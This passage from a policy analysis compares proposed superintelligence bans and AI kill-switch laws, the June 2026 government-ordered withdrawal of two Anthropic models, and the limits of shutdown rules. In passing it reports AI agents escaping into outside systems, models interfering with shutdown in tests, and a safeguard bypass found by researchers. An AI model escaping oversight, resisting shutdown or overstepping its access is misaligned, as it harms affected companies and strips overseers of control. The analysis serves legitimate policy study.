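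MIRI's researchers conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but could be weakened by advances in AI, which have continued in the year since.

### Aguirre's caps and the non-removable kill switch

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. His proposed ban covers any system trained with more than 10^27 FLOP or running at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Training with 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.9 billion at October's price.

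The second cap limits inference, which a training limit does not cover, so it acts as a governor whose numerical limit is set by law. Its effect depends on what counts as one system. If all copies of a model count together, the cap could restrict a popular chatbot just because millions of people use it. If each copy counts alone, a thousand cooperating agents could stay legal while together using a thousand times the computing power of one.

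Below the caps, the duties rise with the number of properties in which a system is strong:

- With one, a company might need to show regulators that the system is safe enough for its use.
- With two, it must register the system before training and prove its safety to national authorities before release.
- With all three, it must get approval before training, and the finished system must meet specifications that include a non-removable kill switch.

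Aguirre's proposal is the closest to the three-band rule. The server agent is highly autonomous, and if its model were also general and intelligent enough, it would need the kill switch regardless of its developer's revenue. Aguirre does not seem to require a second switch, but he does want hardware controls, including licensed chips. These would mainly enforce the caps, but they could also serve as a backup at a different point from the developer's switch.

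The thousandfold gap between Aguirre's ban and MIRI's probably has a lot to do with how much each trusts safeguards. Aguirre would allow a very capable system if regulators accepted evidence that people could control it. MIRI's treaty would stop development until there was good reason to think such evidence could exist.

### Limits on how AI improves

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would limit a method of AI development. According to AI Special Session, a campaign for immediate legislation, the report proposes a standby power for the state to cap automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. The report recommends against imposing the cap now, but the campaign wants it to start at once and wants Governor Newsom to call a special session of the legislature before he leaves office in January.

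The campaign's main argument is that the danger would be clear only when it was too late to act. For example, suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to build a new generation of its model, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The second takes 6 months, the third 3 and the fourth 6 weeks. If officials needed three months to establish the risk and impose a cap, that would be a quarter of the time needed to build the first generation but all of the time needed for the third. The halving is an assumption. Progress might speed up more slowly, because experiments also need computing power and faster researchers don't automatically get more of it. In that case, the standby power would be safer.

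An immediate cap would need a unit of measurement, and the best choice is not obvious. The state could limit the computing power that agents spend on AI research, or require a person to approve each large experiment. A computing limit is easier to audit, but an agent may need little computation to find a better training method. Required approval formally preserves human judgment, but a tired reviewer may approve everything.

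A proposed California ballot initiative, number 25-0034A1, would have regulated each increase in AI capability. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), describes a seven-member AI Safety Commission that would set a capability threshold. The initiative would cover companies that had systems above the threshold, did substantial AI research in the state, and were large enough by measures such as valuation, capital raised or spending, which would include a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

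Covered companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities and file a yearly plan addressing loss of control and other harms. The commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) says more simply that the commission could limit an expansion if the company's safety plan was inadequate. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's California revenue, and some willful violations would have been felonies.

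The measure set no upper limit, so a company with good plans could have kept expanding its AI's capabilities indefinitely. The commission would have had to decide what counted as an expansion. A new model clearly would, but it is less clear whether giving a model more computing power per answer, or adding a tool to an old model, would count. The initiative does not appear to have reached the November 2026 ballot. In his recommendations later that month, Newsom asked the legislature for some similar powers.

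### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Where the line is | How to measure it | Duties below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Beating humans in most domains, or able to disempower humanity | No fixed test | Freeze above 10^25 operations, then charter and approval |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for later training | Chip tracking and inspection | Reporting and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |
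| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Compute accounting and chip controls | Rising with autonomy, generality and intelligence, up to a kill switch |
| California's standby cap | Material risk of catastrophe from automated AI research | Not yet specified | Other recommendations, including shutdown procedures |
| Initiative 25-0034A1 | No ceiling, review of each expansion | Threshold set by a commission | Yearly plan and certification |

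### Who wants a cutoff

Support for a cutoff comes from AI researchers, some AI company employees and an unusual mix of political figures. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both attended a conference on the issue.

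Some people who worry about the same risks do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a more measured approach was needed.

### Rivalry with China

The most common objection is that a domestic cutoff would not stop developers abroad. If the United States paused and China did not, Americans would lose their lead and still face superintelligence, built by a rival under rules they had no say in. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The objection has some force against the Sanders bill, because its freeze would start immediately and not depend on any agreement.

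Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department toward an international ban. The comparison is helpful up to a point, since inspectors could count missiles and could probably count large clusters of chips. But a missile treaty did not have to deal with missiles becoming more powerful through a software update.

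The disagreement depends on whether the first country to build such a system could control it. If it could, arriving second might be very damaging, and a one-sided pause would be a serious mistake. Otherwise, winning the race would bring the catastrophe sooner. Trump also said that the United States leads China by a lot, and a large lead would make a short pause less risky. A three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year one. Congress could reduce the risk further by making the cutoff take effect only when China accepted an equivalent limit. This would answer the objection almost completely, but it would let China decide whether there is a limit at all.

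### Vague definitions and lost benefits

Opponents have a stronger case on the bill's definitions. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and this bill carries 20 years in prison. A cautious company might abandon harmless work because a prosecutor could argue that its model beats humans in most domains. The recklessness requirement helps, since a developer would have to disregard a known risk, but it is hard to know the risk of crossing a limit that isn't clearly defined. Numerical limits like those MIRI and Aguirre use would fix the vagueness but bring back the weaknesses of compute thresholds. A better fix would be for the department to publish tests with threshold scores and promise not to prosecute companies whose models score below them.

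A cutoff would also delay any benefits of the forbidden systems. After Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for the ban in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Tom's Hardware reported the exchange in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI. Under his bill, researchers could keep using released models and train specialized ones below 10^25 operations.

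This reply is adequate if the breakthroughs come from narrow tools, but much weaker if they need general systems stronger than today's. Supporters of a cutoff can answer that it would only delay a cure, while a loss of control over AI may be permanent. But patients would die during the delay, and how many depends on how long the pause lasts. A pause with no fixed end is therefore harder to defend than one that expires unless Congress renews it.

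### The President's policy

The Trump administration opposes mandatory limits in principle. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes national security measures. Trump promised at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted by Common Dreams. He also ordered the government to replace the word "artificial" with "super", and the White House followed with a presidential action on September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new wording will make debates about a superintelligence ban confusing, but it would not change the bill, which defines its own term.

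The best argument for the administration's position is that nobody yet knows which abilities are dangerous, that rules written too early would protect the large companies that can afford charters, and that the government can act against specific threats when they appear. AI executives had also promised at a White House lunch to police themselves. Casar replies that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, which makes it harder to argue that only outsiders want rules. However, what they asked for doesn't require a permanent ban.

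The Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a ban would need many Republican votes or a different President. A limit that Trump negotiated with China would avoid the veto, and Sanders has urged him to seek one.

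## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

Lawmakers have proposed letting an AI model's developer, a federal department, a state or a national minister shut the model down. The U.S. government has already used such a power without any of these proposals becoming law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide, using an export law that Congress had not written for AI. The evidence for that order looks weak in hindsight, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

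### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban applied both in the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

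The letter did not cover Americans, but Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

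According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could shut the models down itself, since they ran on computers it controlled. If the weights had been available for download, the order would have done little. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it might have kept its American customers online. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that ability would not have helped here without a record of which users were foreign.

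The shutdown hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a transatlantic security think tank, wrote that it harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a British legal commentary, pointed out that the United Kingdom lost the technology without warning. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, told a court that losing them threatened its survival.

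### The legal basis

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by private letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Officials have often used these "is informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the tool familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

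Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its two legal citations. One was a rule on military intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no military use. The other was a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The government would have a harder time showing that answering a prompt exports anything, because a user abroad receives text but never the weights or source code. Under Commerce's own 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it, and the department has long classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model by distillation, using its answers to train their own. But the rules do not treat object code,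 the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a deemed export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal theory was at least plausible on its face. Commerce could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, which was in dispute.

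Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, mainly objected that no standard governed the decision. He called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts." The export rules did not establish how dangerous a model had to be to justify an order, what proof the department needed, or what a company had to do to get its model back. He argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process.

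Legion sued on June 23 to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The courts therefore never settled the matter, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another company.

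### What the government knew

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the bugs in it, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

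Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, and the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

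Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is right, the office best placed to judge the safeguards did not share the department's concern, although it may have reached that opinion only after the order. Kessler also admitted that no interagency review took place (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licenses, but he said that letters of this kind do not need their approval.

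A few days of testing could have settled the dispute by showing how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do with other tools. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards, with four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. The scale would give officials something definite to ask for. But if they apply the first criterion by comparing each new model only with those already on sale, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one step looking large. A fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a chosen year, would avoid this.

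### Leaving the decision to the company

Under Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, only the company would decide when to use its switch. The company usually sees the problem first, knows how its system works, and can act without a hearing. This rule would have kept two useful models online in June, which would have been the better result on the available evidence.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on the company that runs an AI system to order its shutdown. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, but the company did not stop its agents in time.

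A company also has a financial reason to wait. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost the developer $150 million and its customers another $450 million. If the model is out of control, it will do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer expects to pay $1 billion. A developer weighing only its own losses would stop the model when the chance of disaster exceeded 15%, but it should stop at 6% if everyone's losses are counted. The gap tends to widen for larger disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

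Officials have the opposite bias. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop, but they do not bear the losses from an unnecessary shutdown. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. An official facing that public would probably shut down a model at a risk well below 6%. This is a reason to let companies decide first and the government second, with a required standard of proof.

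### A federal department

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, so evidence that a model might soon cause serious harm would not be enough. The sponsors' summary from Ted Lieu's office describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm."

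The bill does not set a standard of proof. The Secretary could act on a strong suspicion or wait for near certainty, and a court would have little to measure the decision against.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out, from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and its operating data, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Investigators would need the weights and data to find out what went wrong, and the company would need them to prove that nothing had gone wrong. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

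A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is refused if no decision is made by then. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Applied to the June dates, this timetable would have required a petition by June 14 and an answer by June 19, 11 days before Commerce lifted its controls. The company could have gone to court as late as August 11. But the official who gave the order also answers the petition, and an official with no good reply can let the five days run out. A short written explanation for any refusal would take the government little effort and would give the court something to review.

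The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no deadline for the court's ruling. The court could presumably suspend an order while it considers the case, as federal appeals courts can with other agency decisions. Without a suspension, a company could win after several months and find that its customers had moved to a competitor.

### A state

Governor Newsom's September 18 executive order gave two California agencies until November 16 to recommend changes in state law. According to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, the recommendations were to cover a kill switch, outside safety evaluators and broader reporting of incidents in which companies lose control of their models. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts,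 including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University.

The report proposes a higher standard of proof than the federal bill but would let officials act earlier. According to UA.News, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, though it would not have to wait for an incident. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and cancel the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each order and update the state's safety guidance.

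In June, the least restrictive measure would probably have been to block the one technique that Amazon had found. Anthropic did that within the 18 days by training a new filter, which it says stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

The company would have to act first. The state could step in when a developer cannot or will not contain the danger, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Developers would prepare containment protocols with their cloud providers, covering how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers, a drill the federal bill lacks. According to the same report,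 a full shutdown would be a last resort, and copies already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

The state would get its evidence from licensed auditors, who would send it unredacted findings. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. CalMatters reported that the experts also want California to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers cannot choose their own. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described "soft pressure" on auditors to keep the laboratories happy.

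A state's power to order a shutdown has limits that a federal power does not. California officials cannot normally see classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and Congress could override the state's law. A state order to a California developer could also cut off users in every other state and country, who did not elect the officials responsible. But many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state inspector can reach the people who run the models within an hour or two.

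Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days. Legislators return on December 7. In a regular session, California's constitution bars them from acting on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of a house agree to waive the rule. A bill introduced on December 7 would normally have to wait until January 7, after Newsom has left office. A special session would avoid the wait. Newsom's deadline may not matter much, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the bill when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

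### A minister with power over data centers

In May 2026, a British member of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centers that run AI. The data centers would need shutdown switches and would hold drills, and the High Court would hear challenges to a shutdown. The amendment does not appear to have become law, and MPs' amendments rarely succeed without the government's support.

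Unlike the other three proposals, this one acts on the data center, so a minister would not need the developer's cooperation. That helps if the developer is foreign, uncooperative or unknown. Mondaq's commentary notes that other companies' data centers host nearly all of today's AI systems, so disconnecting users from a data center or closing it would work against most of them. Local copies are harder to stop because someone must reach each device and its owner may disable the switch.

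The shutdown power would apply only within Britain, but many British customers use models that run in other countries. Closing a data center in Slough would not stop a model in Virginia, and it would cut off every other customer in the building unless the operator could isolate the right machines. Drills would help operators learn whether they can do this.

Britain's existing powers would not fill the gap. The Export Control Act 2002 could cover some AI software, but it is meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, so it would not directly stop a British company from using a dangerous model at home.

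The High Court would probably be a weaker check than it sounds. In an ordinary challenge to a minister's decision, judges ask whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally. They do not usually re-examine the technical evidence, so a minister who followed the right steps could win even if they were wrong about the danger.

### Speed and due process

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble between Amazon's findings and the June letter. That is very fast for a government, but it would not have saved Knight Capital. A government order is too slow to be the first response to a fast-moving agent. It is more useful against a company that refuses to act or has delayed, perhaps already for days.

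In such cases, the deadline for reporting an incident can matter more than the time officials take to decide. If officials need three days to check a claim, a shutdown order could come five days after the company learned of the problem under California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, it could come after 18 days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks of the June 27 alert, so the longer deadline might have left no time to prevent the break-in.

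Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new federal agency that could issue a temporary emergency order against a credible and acute threat after a 72-hour review. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the government missed a deadline. For lesser threats, remedies would range from a patch and closer monitoring to narrower access.

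| Procedure | Evidence required | While the company appeals | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | No published standard | Stayed in force | When Commerce withdrew it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Stays in force | No set date |
| California's report | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Stays in force unless a court suspends it | When the imminent danger has passed |
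| Rasser's agency | Credible acute threat, then independent validation | Courts can review it | When the government misses a deadline or the decision lifts it |

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for a review, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before release. This seems feasible, since CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. But he puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, so two emergencies in the same week could overwhelm it.

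Even a good review would often lead to mistaken orders, because most alarms are probably false. If 10 out of 200 urgent reports describe a real danger, a review that catches 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms would confirm 9 real dangers and 19 false alarms. About two-thirds of the resulting orders would be mistakes. That is still far better than the 190 mistakes that would come from acting on every report, but early orders should do as little harm as possible if they turn out to be wrong. Mistakenly blocking one technique or pausing one company's agents for three days is tolerable, but the risk of mistakenly cutting off every user in the world is acceptable only if the potential damage is enormous.

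A reasonable design would let officials order a narrow restriction at once on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each wider step. Orders would expire automatically, so the government would have to justify each renewal and the company would not have to wait for a court to lift the order. Developers could object that even a narrow order damages customers' trust, but the expiry date would limit that damage because customers could plan for it.

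### The risk of political misuse

Many observers found the June order suspicious because of Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration, which began when the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. In February and March, the President and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills.

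This is circumstantial evidence of retaliation. The government could have believed Amazon's report, and it reversed the order within weeks. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributes the reversal to a new evaluation of the risks. But without a public record, neither outsiders nor a judge could tell an honest mistake from a punishment.

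Judges have split on the earlier measures. In August, a federal judge in California ruled them illegal and baseless, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim." In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

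The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A law requiring companies to hold a kill switch would give every large developer that kind of ability, which the Pentagon already regards as a threat. Congress would have to decide whether a company may switch off a model that soldiers are using.

An official can also misuse a shutdown power without ordering a shutdown. By the time Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for official tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the conditions as "the price of getting back online." These promises may well improve safety, but no statute required them. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his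 bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the administration's officially voluntary framework for testing before release.

Favoritism could also protect a company from a shutdown. H.R. 9917 would permit the Secretary to order one but would not require it, so a company with friends in government might never receive an order. Competitors could also exploit the power by reporting each other's flaws. Rasser argues that what happened in June was already a case of capture, because one company's private report to a cabinet secretary determined what happened to another company's product.

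Requiring several officials to agree, much as a safety system can require two out of three sensors to agree, offers less protection when the same pressure can affect them all. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two others, but they have no veto, and the President can dismiss all three. Pressure from the White House would therefore affect them together, a common-cause failure that adding a fourth cabinet member would not fix. A second signature from someone the President cannot easily remove would help more. That could be a judge, who might approve an emergency order by telephone within hours, as judges already do with some search warrants.

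California's proposal would need a similar protection. The Governor appoints the heads of the agencies that wrote the report, and the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week the report came out. A state that can both sue a company and shut down its product could use one power to gain an advantage when using the other.

None of these proposals appears to stop the Commerce Department from using export law again. An official who wanted to avoid the new standard of proof could write another letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order the shutdown of an AI model that a company hosts for its customers.

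## What could such a rule fail to stop, and what would it cost?

A kill switch rule would not reach copies of a model that run outside the developer's control, and it would do little to prevent harm that happens before anyone notices. A backup switch helps if the first one breaks, but it solves neither problem and can give attackers a second target. Most of the cost would probably come from using the switch, because many companies have no tested replacement for the model they depend on.

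### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer can stop only the copies it hosts. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro (*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*) that AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, so anyone trying to switch it off would first have to find all of it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worse case, in which many copies run on a network of hijacked computers.

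A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, ban users or watch for misuse, and anyone can strip out the model's safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute. In the institute's hacking tests, the best downloadable models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home graphics card have matched the frontier within a year.

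On those figures, a switch on a closed model controls a dangerous hacking ability for about half a year before a similar ability is available without a switch. The delay is still useful because defenders can use it to fix their systems. It may be longer for the newest abilities, because AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

The objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than for loss of control. TJ Marlin of Guardrail Technologies supports the AI Kill Switch Act in principle, but he told Computer Weekly that criminals can run open or foreign copies, so the bill "controls providers, not crime." In a loss of control, whoever runs a downloaded model can still unplug it, and the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this summer all involved models the companies ran themselves. If the most capable models stay closed,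 the first serious escapes will probably also happen on systems that a kill switch can shut down.

A law could protect the switch by forbidding companies to release the weights of any model in the restricted band. Such a ban would hurt companies and researchers. Companies can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not changing. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety research. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The ban would also apply only to developers within the law's reach.

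### Foreign models

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage without making anyone safer from foreign AI, because American law does not govern Chinese systems.

American companies already use a lot of Chinese AI. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share is a poor estimate for the whole economy. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, which inflates it, but it also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

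A kill switch rule could push more companies in that direction. A business that fears losing its model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June, has a reason to download one that nobody can withdraw. The rule would then increase the use of the models it cannot stop. This effect is probably modest, because the three companies that a House investigation examined said they chose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that one of the three, Cursor, a coding tool that built its own model on a Chinese one, plans to explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk.

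American law can reach some foreign models through the American companies that host them. The AI Kill Switch Act could cover such hosts, but few are likely to earn $500 million from a single Chinese model, and many Chinese models may have cost less than $100 million in computing to develop. A duty on cloud companies like the one in SB 1047 would cover more of these models if it had lower thresholds.

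The House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and starting a national program to build American open-weight models. The program would reduce dependence on China, but a kill switch couldn't stop those models either. Only China's government can order the shutdown of a model that a Chinese company runs in China, so a real solution would need an agreement with Beijing, not another switch in the United States.

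### Harm before anyone notices

Marlin considers detection the bottleneck, because people can't shut down what they haven't noticed. Two incidents this summer support him. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems through an internet connection that a vendor should not have given them. Anthropic could presumably have stopped those tests at any time, but did not know it had a reason to.

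Even a person who sees an alert may be unable to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a human reviewer needs for real control: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. A kill switch supplies only the last. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. That is sooner than the 15 days in the kill switch bill, but OpenAI's models were loose for less than seven days.

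This objection applies less to a governor than to a switch, because a governor works while nobody is watching. If the server agent went wrong for four days, its limits would hold it to 960 restarts and $4,000 of rented capacity, and it could not delete data without approval. Without the governor, the only limit would be how fast the agent could issue commands.

A second switch would not help here, since both would depend on the same person noticing the problem. A second monitor that looks for different signs would help more. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also proposes that if a system has acted faster than its monitors could follow and caused losses, its operator should stop it, audit everything it did during that time, repair the harm, and redesign the monitoring before restarting it.

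### Systems that resist being switched off

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a rational system would have a reason to do this and how a designer could remove that reason.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is not sure what that is. When considering an action, it can act without waiting for the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

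Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

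Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

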